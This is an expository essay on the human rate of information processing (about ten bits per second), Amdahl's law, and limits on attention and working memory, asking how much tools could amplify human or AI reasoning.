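# Human processing speed as a limit on what tools can add to thinking

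## What a tool amplifies and what a bottleneck does to it

Human processing speed is the pace at which a person takes in information, chooses between options and acts on the choice. Researchers have measured it for most of a century, in typists, card memorizers, video-game players and volunteers pressing keys in laboratories. They often express the results in bits per second, the unit engineers use for communication lines. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews these measurements and puts the overall figure at about ten bits per second. A home wireless network running at 100 megabits per second carries ten million times as much.

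A slow thinker with fast tools can still get a great deal done. This raises the question of how much tools can help people whose own thinking gets no faster. The question also applies to artificial intelligence, because AI systems now use tools, and an AI that reads and decides faster than a person might get more out of them.

### The core reasoner and its tools

In any system that uses tools, the core reasoner is the part that sets goals, interprets results and chooses the next step. In a person it is the brain, and in an AI system it is the trained model. In tool-based amplification, tools increase what the whole system can achieve without changing the core reasoner.

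A shop owner deciding whether to open on Sundays chooses which costs to include, types them into a spreadsheet and looks at the total. The spreadsheet does thousands of additions in less time than she needs to find the right cell. But she has to notice if the wage figure looks wrong, or if the answer depends on a guess about the number of customers. A faster spreadsheet would not speed up this part of the work.

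The second case is a language model with a code interpreter, which runs the programs the model writes and returns their output. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which its model Claude receives a program for training a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must still produce correct results, which a fixed set of checks confirms. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Without the interpreter, it could only guess at the running time.

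In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup on this test, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. The core reasoner changed when the newer model replaced the older one, so the rise shouldn't be read as tool-based amplification. Measuring what the interpreter adds would require comparing the same model's results with and without it. Similarly, learning long division changes a person's core reasoner a little, whereas buying a calculator gives her a tool without changing it.

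### Bits, entropy, throughput and latency

The units come from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred, such as how a fair coin landed. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) gave the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which can store one bit. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, so picking one of 32 equally likely symbols carries five bits.

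Options are rarely equally likely. Entropy extends the measure to that case. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and it gives the average number of bits one gains by learning the outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most tosses merely confirm what one expected, and a coin with two heads has none. Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Inference*, draw out the consequence for human behavior: a message that the receiver already knows or fully anticipates carries no information for that receiver, however long it is.

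Throughput is the amount of task-relevant information a system handles per second. A teletype that sends ten symbols a second from a set of 32 has a throughput of at most 50 bits per second, and less if the text is predictable. The definition is limited to task-relevant information because otherwise one could make a typist's information rate as large as one liked by timing her key presses more and more finely, for example by distinguishing a press of 91 milliseconds from one of 92. Zheng and Meister avoid this by fixing a task first. If the task is copying a manuscript, only the typist's choice of keys counts, not how long she holds each one down.

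Latency is the delay between a request or stimulus and the response to it. A parcel of hard drives that takes a day to arrive can have high throughput, but its latency is a day.

None of these quantities measures importance. Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so a yes-or-no answer to "Shall we sell the company?" carries at most one bit, the same amount as a fair coin flip.

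### Four limits that are easy to confuse

"People think slowly" can refer to at least four different limits, and a tool that relieves one may not help with the others.

One limit is rate, the throughput just defined. Another is the number of items a person can hold in mind and operate on at once, which psychologists call working memory. Multiplying 47 by 86 in one's head is hard mainly because, although each step is easy, one has to remember the partial products (3,760 and 282) while doing the next step. A pencil removes most of the difficulty without making any single step faster.

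People are also limited in how many tasks they can pursue at once. When two tasks compete for attention, the second has to wait, a delay psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister add the example of chess, in which even grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a powerful advantage. A stage that handles one item at a time, and so limits the speed of the whole process, is called a serial bottleneck. This limit is separate from rate. A mind that could follow a hundred conversations at once, at the ordinary human pace, would be no quicker in any one of them, but its total throughput would be a hundred times larger.

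Delay is the remaining one, and AI systems show how it differs from rate. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews business accounts for signs of compromise. Over 330 reviews, the agent took 175 seconds on average and wrote only about 740 tokens, or roughly four tokens a second. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about four characters of English.) Most of that time was spent waiting for tools to answer one call after another, not writing, so a faster model would have saved little time. Running several calls at once would have saved more. When each step needs the answer from the one before, delay limits the speed of the whole task even if the rate is high.

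### Amdahl's law

How much a slow stage limits overall speed depends on its share of the work. The standard way to calculate this comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, doubted that connecting many processors to work on one problem would bring the large gains many engineers expected. About 40 percent of the instructions in production runs went on what he called data management housekeeping, and this work appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A special-purpose machine might halve this overhead but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Even then, the overhead alone would limit the speedup to between five and seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel speed was "wasted" unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

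His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name is short. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on the part one can speed up, and let s be the factor by which that part gets faster. The whole job then gets faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p), which depends only on the part that nobody has sped up.

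Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, two spent reading and deciding and eight spent carrying out the decisions, so p is 0.8. A tool that makes execution 100 times faster cuts the eight hours to 4.8 minutes and the whole job to 2.08 hours, a gain of about 4.8. Even instant execution would save only another 4.8 minutes, so no tool that speeds up execution alone can take the gain past 5. Reading and deciding, which were hardly worth speeding up when they took a fifth of the time, now take 96 percent of it. If they also become ten times faster, they take 12 minutes, the whole job takes just under 17, and the gain over the original ten hours is about 36.

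Amdahl's law also applies to organizations. Anthropic cites it in describing how human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), a well-known reply to Amdahl, reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. On three practical problems, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, Gustafson and his colleagues obtained speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Amdahl's formula would allow only about 110 to 200 for a job of fixed size. The speedups were higher because the problems were scaled up to suit the machine. People who get a more powerful computer usually give it a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and let it run for as long as before. Loading the program and other serial steps took no longer for the bigger problem, so their share of the total work shrank.

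In the ten-hour job, this means that if the person still works ten hours, two deciding and eight using the fast tool, she completes what would have taken 802 hours unaided. That is about an 80-fold gain, so the ceiling of 5 no longer applies. But the calculation assumes that two hours of deciding are enough to direct a hundred times as much execution. That might be true of a simulation on a finer grid, but it is much less plausible for a hundred different contracts, because someone has to read each one.

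In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) builds a model of human work with AI agents around this point. Some fraction of the decisions in a task are new to the agent, meaning it cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions and also check the output. If that fraction stays constant, human effort grows linearly with the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and names conditions that would break it, such as automated tests taking over the checking or an agent learning the person's intentions as the task goes on. An important empirical question is therefore whether the amount a person has to decide grows with the task or stays fixed.

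### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument that an AI could get more from tools than people have runs as follows.

1. A person's core reasoner is slow, and it handles one demanding task at a time.
2. Nobody can raise its speed by much, whether by training, by drugs or by a faster connection to the brain.
3. Tools, notation and organizations get round the limit only in part, because people still have to decide what they want done and judge what comes back.
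4. An AI's core reasoner does not have this limit.
5. Therefore an AI could gain more from tools than people have, with its core reasoner unchanged.

The first two premises are about brains. Zheng and Meister defend the first at length and support part of the second by predicting that a person with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate with a computer at about ten bits per second, and might as well use a telephone.

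Premise 3 is about work, and it allows for large gains. One way to make it exact, given in *Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026), is to divide the human work that an AI agent takes over by the human time spent planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. In this model, better agents with better memory can push the time spent on questions and review toward zero. Planning time never quite disappears, because each task contains something new that a person has to convey by speaking or typing at human speed. Reuse softens the limit, since a plan that runs a thousand times takes a thousandth of the planning time per run. Premise 3 therefore requires only that the human share stay large enough to matter.

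Premise 4 is about machines. Zheng and Meister write of future machines that think at kilobits per second. They also note that organizers of tournaments in StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, let programs play against people only if the programs act at a human rate. An AI that escapes the limit on rate may not escape the other three. The account-review agent, for example, spent most of its time waiting.

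"Gain more" in this conclusion can refer to the combined effect of a faster core and a faster tool, as in the gain of 36 in the ten-hour example, or to the effect of the tool alone. To isolate the tool's effect, suppose an AI decides ten times faster than the person but is no faster at unaided execution. It needs 8.2 hours without the tool and 0.28 hours with it, so the tool multiplies its speed by about 29, compared with 4.8 for the person. If the AI is also ten times faster at unaided execution, it needs one hour without the tool and still needs 0.28 hours with it. The multiple falls to about 3.6, which is lower than the person's, even though the AI finishes in 17 minutes and the person in a little over two hours. A faster core therefore guarantees an earlier finish, but it guarantees a larger multiple only if its speed advantage is much greater in deciding than in the work the tool takes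 over.

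## How the figure of ten bits per second is obtained

Premise 1 is that a person's core reasoner is slow, and the main evidence for it is the estimate of ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, based the estimate on published records of how quickly people do things, from a survey of 136 million keystrokes to the results of memory contests. They converted each record into bits per second, and their review appeared in *Neuron* in December 2024. According to The New York Times (2024), Meister got the idea while teaching an introductory class, when he wanted to give his students some basic numbers about the brain and found that nobody had established how fast information flows through it.

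### From actions to bits per second

Imagine an observer trying to predict what a person will do in the next second. Let A stand for the possible actions, each with its probability, and C for the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The information rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

H(A) is the observer's uncertainty about the person's behavior without knowing the context. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the context, for instance because the person makes mistakes. The difference, called mutual information, is the part of the behavior that the context accounts for.

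Suppose a volunteer presses a left or right key once a second, following an arrow that is equally likely to point either way. An observer who can't see the arrow has one bit of uncertainty about each press. If the volunteer never makes a mistake, seeing the arrow removes all of that uncertainty, so the remainder, H(A|C), is 0 and the rate is one bit per second. If she presses the wrong key one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain per press and the rate falls to 0.53 bits per second. If she ignores the arrow and presses at random, the rate is 0.

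In most of Zheng and Meister's examples performance is close to perfect, so the second term is close to zero and only the first needs estimating. A very good typist copying a manuscript reaches 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits and the typist would handle 47 bits per second. But English is highly predictable. Shannon estimated in 1951 that a reader who knows the preceding text gains only about one bit from each new character, which brings the typist's rate down to about ten bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes this as a choice among roughly 1,000 strings of letters that the typist could produce in the next second (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

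Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which is evidence that the lower figure of ten bits per second doesn't merely reflect a generous discount. Someone who really handled 47 bits per second would find random letters no harder than prose.

The one-bit figure assumes an observer who has already read the text up to that point, so the calculation strictly measures only what the manuscript adds to a prediction from the earlier text. The formula is broader because it includes the earlier text in C and counts its contribution too. The figure of ten bits per second also describes an expert. The volunteers in the keystroke survey averaged 51 words a minute, or a little over four bits per second by the same arithmetic.

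### Taking the fingers out

To check whether typists think faster than they can move, Zheng and Meister looked for activities in which people take in information first and move later.

One estimate comes from blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which the competitor inspects a scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In January 2023 an American teenager, Tommy Cherry, did this in 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements (the preprint gives 10¹⁶, an error that doesn't affect the result). This is close to 2⁶⁵, so identifying one arrangement takes about 65 bits, and 65 bits in 5.5 seconds is 11.8 bits per second. Dividing by the full 12.78 seconds would give 5.1. Blindfolded solvers tend to spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If hand speed were the main limit, one would expect turning to take much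 longer.

Inspection required memory as well as perception, because Cherry had to remember the cube for several seconds, and that could have slowed him down. Zheng and Meister therefore also consider Speed Cards, in which contestants study a shuffled deck for as long as they like but can't begin to recall it until five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second, so having to remember for much longer did not lower the rate.

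In another memory contest, 5 Minute Binary, the record is 1,467 binary digits memorized in 300 seconds, or 4.9 bits per second. Both contests measure how fast champions memorize arbitrary sequences, but the rates differ by a factor of more than three, perhaps partly because one is a sprint and the other lasts five minutes.

### The twelve measurements

Zheng and Meister list twelve activities, with rates from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

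| Activity | Time scale | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 min | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 300 s |
| Choice-reaction experiments | minutes | about 5 | Time to respond to one of several lamps |
| Tetris, top players | minutes | about 7 | Up to 36 placements per piece |
| StarCraft, professionals | minutes | 10 | Actions per minute, at 1 bit each |
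| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 | 10 characters a second, at 1 bit each |
| Laboratory movement tasks | about 15 s | 10–12 | Moving quickly between small targets |
| Blindfolded Rubik's cube | 12.78 s | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 s of inspection |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 | 160 words a minute, at 1 bit per character |
| Speed Cards | 12.74 s | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 s |
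| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 | Letters per eye fixation, at 1 bit each |
| Recognizing objects | ½ s | 30–50 | Drawings named after a brief display |
| Speech in 17 languages | under 1 min | 39 | Information per syllable times syllables per second |

Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* gives the measured range as about 5 to 20 bits per second, which excludes the last three rows of the table. Some of the lower entries are also imprecise. For StarCraft, Zheng and Meister calculate 16.7 bits per second in their appendix from a peak of 1,000 actions a minute, but the table lists 10. For Tetris, they assume 36 equally likely placements for a piece and three or four pieces a second. A choice among 36 carries 5.2 bits, so these inputs give 16 to 21 bits per second, more than double the 7 in the table.

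None of these discrepancies moves a result outside the range of a few bits to a few tens of bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that their estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of two, and that their argument concerns much larger factors.

### Counting by sounds, by words and by eye movements

Much of the spread comes from differences in how information is counted. The speech figure of 39 bits per second comes from Coupé and colleagues, who in 2019 multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables spoken per second. The result was similar across languages because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. In *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, Moore (2025) places this rate at the level of speech sounds and compares it with Bergey and DeDeo's estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of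 words.

Both figures can be right. A diner who hears "Could you pass the s" has a good idea of how the sentence ends, so the remaining sounds give her little new information. They add much more to a syllable-based estimate that mostly ignores the rest of the sentence. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the figure of 39 still includes much of the redundancy of language. Their table lists 39 for speaking and 13 for listening to speech, although listeners keep up with speakers.

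The reading rate is too high for a different reason, which is that it assumes the eye takes in new letters every time it rests on a spot. Readers often look back or fixate the same word twice. Each fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives between 28 letters a second (seven in 250 milliseconds) and 45 (nine in 200). Measured speeds are lower. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites 238 words a minute for adults reading English non-fiction. At five characters a word, that is about 20 characters a second, or 20 bits a second. According to Zheng and Meister's appendix, a speed reader triples the usual pace by reaching 700 words a minute, which implies a usual pace of about 233.

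Typing comes to about 10 bits per second, speech to 13 and reading to 20, excluding the predictable part of the text. Treating all letters as equally likely would raise typing to 47 and reading to 93. The choice of convention therefore matters more than the difference between any two of these activities.

Object recognition still gives a high rate. In 1956, Sziklai showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. All of them recognized at least one object, most recognized two, and one person recognized three. If each object is one of about 1,000 that an adult can name, it carries ten bits, so recognizing two in half a second gives 40 bits per second. But the half second covers only the time the drawings were in view. Viewers could keep working out what they had seen after the frame disappeared, and they didn't have to repeat the task half a second later. The result therefore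 describes a short burst, and the sustained rate could be much lower.

### Earlier estimates

Psychologists began measuring people in bits soon after Shannon's paper of 1948. In 1952 Hick asked volunteers to respond to flashing lamps, each with its own key, and varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman restated the result in bits a year later, and psychologists now call it the Hick–Hyman law:

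T = a + bH

Here T is the reaction time, H is the entropy of the choice, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Zheng and Meister take a rate of about five bits per second from this work, which makes b about 200 milliseconds per bit. Doubling the number of equally likely lamps, from two to four or from four to eight, adds one bit and therefore about 200 milliseconds. Other designs gave rates from a few bits per second to about ten.

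In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on memory for text, pictures and other material to estimate that people add about two bits per second to long-term memory and hold around a billion bits in all. His rate is compatible with the typist's ten bits per second, because the typist may remember almost none of the words an hour after typing them.

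Zheng and Meister also estimate an upper limit on the information a person could acquire in a lifetime. Someone who took in ten bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. Landauer's total is about thirty times smaller because he used a lower rate and allowed for forgetting.

Before the *Neuron* paper, the figure readers of popular science were most likely to see was 40 bits per second of "conscious processing." It comes from a table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, which the Danish writer Tor Nørretranders made widely known. Xie and Alanwar report that the table lists vision at 10⁷ bits per second, touch at 10⁶, hearing and smell at 10⁵ each and taste at 10³. These are estimates from the 1980s, and nobody has since produced a better total for touch. Zimmermann's maximum of 40 is the same order of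 magnitude as the newer figure of ten. Estimates of sensory input have changed more, with Zheng and Meister's figure about a hundred times Zimmermann's.

### A billion bits in

They derive their figure from the cones, the cells in the eye that do most of the work of daytime vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, and random noise shifts it by about 1 millivolt. It can change about 20 times a second. For a channel with noise of this kind, the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest possible rate as

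capacity = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Power goes with the square of voltage, so S/N is about 100², or 10,000. The logarithm is 13.3, and multiplying by 20 gives roughly 270 bits per second for one cone. Six million cones make 1.6 billion bits per second for one eye. Zheng and Meister round this to 10⁹, divide it by ten and call the result, 10⁸, the sifting number. (Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, the press release, quotes Meister as speaking of a "trillion" bits, which is a thousand times the paper's figure.)

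The ratio depends heavily on where one measures. About a million nerve fibers leave the eye. If each fires 50 times a second and each spike carries two bits, the optic nerve transmits at most 100 million bits per second, and the ratio drops to 10⁷. Koch and colleagues, whose work Xie and Alanwar describe, recorded from the corresponding cells in guinea pigs, scaled the result up to a human retina, and got about 10⁷ bits per second, which makes the ratio 10⁶.

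Zheng and Meister also treat the two sides of the comparison differently, removing predictability from the typist's output but not from the eye's input. Their figure for the cones is a capacity, the most they could transmit if the light on each one varied in the most informative way. In an ordinary scene, neighboring cones receive similar light, and most of the view hardly changes from one twentieth of a second to the next. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that neurons seldom run at capacity. Treating both sides alike would shrink the ratio, though probably not enough to remove the puzzle. By their estimate, a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second, as much as the whole person's behavior. They leave open why so many neurons yield so little and why thought proceeds one step at a time.

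### Movement, learning and the choice of task

The figure of ten bits per second leaves out unconscious signals, such as those that correct a person's ankles, knees and back as she crosses a rocky beach while talking on the phone. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting such signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate," although he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight." In 2025, he and Andrew Pruszynski published a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of the comment, the limit appears to hold for deliberate cognition, but the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information throughput.

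Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a stake in the answer, has calculated how much higher the rate would be. Its calculation uses 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. Specifying one of ten positions takes 3.3 bits, so posture alone needs about 465 bits per second. This is a poor estimate of throughput because it treats every joint as free to jump to any position at any moment, whereas joints move together and a knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago. It also includes movements that don't affect what the person is doing.

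Sauerbrei's own examples are harder to dismiss. Zheng and Meister count the actions that matter to a task, and if the task is to stay upright on loose rocks, the corrections matter a great deal. They respond by distinguishing an "outer brain," which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain," which makes the decisions, and they assign the ten bits to the inner one. This is reasonable, but it means they give up the claim in their abstract that ten bits per second is the throughput of "a human being." Their one piece of evidence that fast motor control can also have a low rate is a figure of 0.62 bits per second, which they calculated from published measurements of a tethered fly turning with its surroundings. Those measurements covered a single axis of movement, and nobody has done the equivalent for a whole animal or for a person catching her balance.

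According to Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the measure counts only the choice behind a movement. When a skilled solver turns one face of a Rubik's cube, the fingers find their grip, the muscles coordinate and touch corrects small errors, but all of this serves the single choice to make that turn. The measure also leaves out shared background. A customer who says "the usual" at a café transmits very little information, but the barista remembers the rest and makes a particular drink with a particular milk, so a low rate is compatible with large effects.

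Another objection is that people may absorb a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up among vertical stripes. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw only a range of about 40 degrees. The experience changed the wiring of their visual cortex, but log₂(180/40) is about 2, so even a brain that learned the new range perfectly would have acquired only about two bits. The same statistics apply everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needn't learn them separately at each spot.

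This works well for general properties of images, such as the range of angles or colors. It works much less well for the unconscious learning of particulars, such as an accent or the faces one passes every day. Zheng and Meister grant that information could bypass perception in some such way, but say that no one has made a convincing proposal for it.

The method requires a task, because without one the result would grow with the precision of the measurement. Zheng and Meister therefore choose activities with a clear criterion of success, and they acknowledge that this excludes others, such as dancing and dreaming. The result also depends on the material used in the task. A typist copying pages filled with a single repeated letter, for example, would score close to zero. The review's figures are therefore the highest rates that people reach in tasks with well-defined answers, not averages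 over a working day or a lifetime.

### What the figure shows about consciousness

The measured rate of behavior sets a minimum for the rate of processing in the brain. If a typist's keystrokes carry ten bits per second from the manuscript, every stage between her eyes and her fingers must pass on at least that much about it. The evidence for a maximum is indirect. Champions have strong reasons to go faster, yet they end up in the same range whether they use their fingers, voices or memories. The measurements support a narrower claim than that of Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into "our conscious thoughts."

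Jiang points out that all these results come from people acting through an ordinary body and a fixed interface. The results do not rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behavior. Whether such a stream exists, and how fast it might be, is an open empirical question.

The method also doesn't separate conscious choices from unconscious ones. An expert typist doesn't consciously decide on each key, but every keystroke counts. Someone who sits still and watches a film makes almost no choices, so her measured rate is close to zero even though she is experiencing the film.

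Zheng and Meister attribute many people's sense of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail at a single glance to an illusion known as subjective inflation. Actually seeing that much would take far more than ten bits per second. The eye resolves little detail or color a few degrees from the center of gaze, as anyone can confirm by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the words around it. The periphery seems sharp because it becomes sharp whenever one looks there. Zheng and Meister are also unconvinced by stories of photographic memory. The best evidence is a 1970 report of a woman who could memorize a pattern of 10,000 random dots in two minutes, a rate of nearly 100 bits per second, and no supporting study has followed in more than half a century.

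These replies are strong arguments that people can't retain or use everything in front of them. They are weaker as claims about experience itself, because most of the tests depend on what a person can report and would miss any experience that fades before the person can describe it.

*Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) tries to count the bits in experience directly. It assigns about 200,000 bits to each distinguishable moment and allows 15 such moments a second, which makes three million bits per second, or 300,000 times Zheng and Meister's figure. But the 200,000 bits are the length of a description of the stimulus. They measure experience only if people experience everything in the description, which Zheng and Meister deny.

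## Limits on attention, working memory and reading

Premise 1 also includes the claim that a person handles one demanding task at a time. Psychologists have tested this claim separately from processing speed by giving people two tasks at once. They have also measured how long people take to switch tasks, how much they can hold in mind and how fast they read.

### Two tasks at once

Even very simple tasks interfere with each other in the laboratory, although people chat while driving and read magazines on exercise bikes with apparent ease. In *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, Pashler (1994) reviewed decades of experiments with the same basic design. For example, a volunteer hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, then sees a letter and presses the matching key. The experimenter varies the time between the tone and the letter.

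When the gap between the tone and the letter is long, the tone barely affects the response to the letter. As the gap shrinks, the response to the tone often stays about as fast, but the response to the letter slows down. At the shortest gaps, showing the letter a millisecond earlier can make the reaction to it a millisecond longer, so the key press comes no sooner. This delay is called the psychological refractory period. It also appears when one response uses the hand and the other uses the voice, the eyes or a foot, so competition for the same muscles can't explain it. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* (2022), the second response can be delayed by half a second or more. At 30 miles an hour, a half-second delay in braking adds about seven meters to a car's stopping distance.

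Pashler compares the mind to a bank with one teller to find out which part of the task has to wait. You wait longer if the customer ahead of you talks to the teller for longer, but not if he counts his money slowly after leaving the window. You also lose no time if you fill in your deposit slip slowly while he is still at the window. Pashler proposes that choosing a response needs the teller, while seeing the stimulus and carrying out the response mostly do not.

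Experiments support this. When Pashler and Christian had volunteers answer the first stimulus with three key presses instead of one, the first task ended 489 milliseconds later, but the second response came only 64 milliseconds later, much as the bank comparison predicts for a customer counting his money. Dimming the second stimulus, which corresponds to filling in the slip slowly, had less effect at short gaps than at long ones. McCann and Johnston made the second choice harder by scrambling which key went with which shape. This added about 60 milliseconds to the second response whatever the gap, as the comparison predicts for extra time at the window.

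Besides key presses, the limit applies to recalling a memorized word and mentally rotating a letter, which have to wait while a person chooses a response to something else. People can still recognize familiar shapes during that time. In informal trials, Pashler and a colleague found that silently subtracting sevens interfered dramatically with choosing responses, which suggests that private thought uses the same stage of processing. In Pashler's explanation, people can drive while thinking about something else because much of driving consists of watching for events, which they can do while thinking. They can drop the thought when a pedestrian steps out.

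### What practice does to the delay

In 1994 Pashler knew of no evidence that practice removes the delay, though he thought the question needed more study. Later experiments showed that practice can greatly reduce it. In *Can Practice Eliminate the Psychological Refractory Period Effect?* (1999), Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston trained six people for 36 sessions. The delay fell from 353 milliseconds to about 40, and for one person it disappeared.

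Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, came closer to eliminating the delay from doing two tasks at once, and with less training. Their volunteers named the pitch of a tone as "one," "two" or "three" and pressed one of three keys to show the position of a letter. The tone and letter came at the same time, neither task had priority, and the experimenters paid for speed. In the second session, combining the tasks slowed the spoken answer by 121 milliseconds and the key press by 46. By the fifth session, after about 2,000 trials of each task, the delays were 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero.

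The same volunteers then had to answer the tone first, as in the usual design, and the delay returned. Schumacher and colleagues concluded that the delay comes at least partly from a strategy for keeping responses in order. Defenders of the bottleneck explain the near-zero delays differently. The practiced key press took 283 milliseconds and the spoken answer 456, so people may have finished choosing the key before they began choosing the word. In that case, a bottleneck that handles one choice at a time would cause no delay.

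Schumacher and colleagues tested this by scrambling the keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow. After six sessions, some people could still do both tasks at once with almost no loss in performance, while others did considerably worse than on each task alone. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2007) say it is still debated whether practice had removed the bottleneck.

The dispute matters less for premise 1 than it might seem, because the near-zero interference between tasks came after thousands of repetitions of the same few responses. A manager reading a contract while listening to a budget proposal has had no such practice at either task, and her choices are new each time.

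### Changing tasks and resuming them

People who can't do two tasks together can alternate between them, but alternating takes time too. In a design that Rogers and Monsell introduced in 1995, volunteers see pairs such as "G7." They classify the letter as a vowel or consonant for two trials, then the digit as odd or even for the next two, and so on. According to Monsell's 2003 review, *Task Switching*, a response that normally takes about 500 milliseconds typically takes 200 milliseconds longer on the first trial after a change. Time to prepare reduces this delay but usually doesn't remove it.

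Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, suggest that switching tasks is slow because of how the brain concentrates. Strong activity in the neurons that represent the current task protects it from distraction, but the activity persists and interferes with the next task. Weaker activity would let people switch faster but make them easier to distract.

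Even very short interruptions can cause errors. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people carry out a fixed sequence of steps on a computer. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 2.8 seconds doubled it.

Delays in offices are far longer. Mark, González and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, observed information workers and found that when people returned to interrupted work on the same day, they did so after about 25 minutes on average. They had usually spent the interval on other work, typically more than one piece of it. The figure therefore measures how long a task waits, although popular accounts often present a figure of this size as the time it takes to regain concentration.

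### How much a person can hold in mind

The best-known number for working memory comes from George Miller's 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. People who hear a list of random digits can usually repeat about seven of them. Miller asked whether the limit was a number of items or an amount of information, which matters for any attempt to measure thought in bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits), seven decimal digits (about 23 bits) or five one-syllable words (about 50 bits, at ten bits per word). The total information varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold.

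Miller measured memory in chunks, which are groups of items that practice has made into a single unit. The digits 106614921945 are twelve items to most people who see only digits, but three chunks to a reader who recognizes 1066, 1492 and 1945 as the years of the Battle of Hastings, Columbus's first voyage and the end of the Second World War.

In 1973 Chase and Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner, so his advantage came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces rather than from a larger general memory.

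Seven is probably too high an estimate of how many chunks a person can hold in working memory. Someone who hears a phone number can repeat it silently and break it into groups, and both tricks raise the apparent limit. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that made such tricks difficult and estimated the limit at three to five chunks. Luck and Vogel had found a similar limit in 1997. They showed people colored squares for a tenth of a second and, about a second later, showed either the same squares or a set with one color changed. People noticed nearly every change with up to three squares but missed more and more changes from four upward.

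Psychologists still disagree about what happens when people try to remember more than four items. On one theory, memory has a few fixed slots, each holding one item. On the other, it is a shared resource that people can spread over any number of items, so each memory gets less precise as the number grows. Zhang and Luck (2008) had people remember colored squares and then pick the color of one from a continuous wheel. Beyond about three squares, random guesses became more common but the remembered colors got no less precise, which favors slots. Bays and Husain (2008) found that memory for an item's position or angle became less precise even when the number of items rose from one to two, with no sudden change at four, which favors a shared resource. Later models combine the two theories.

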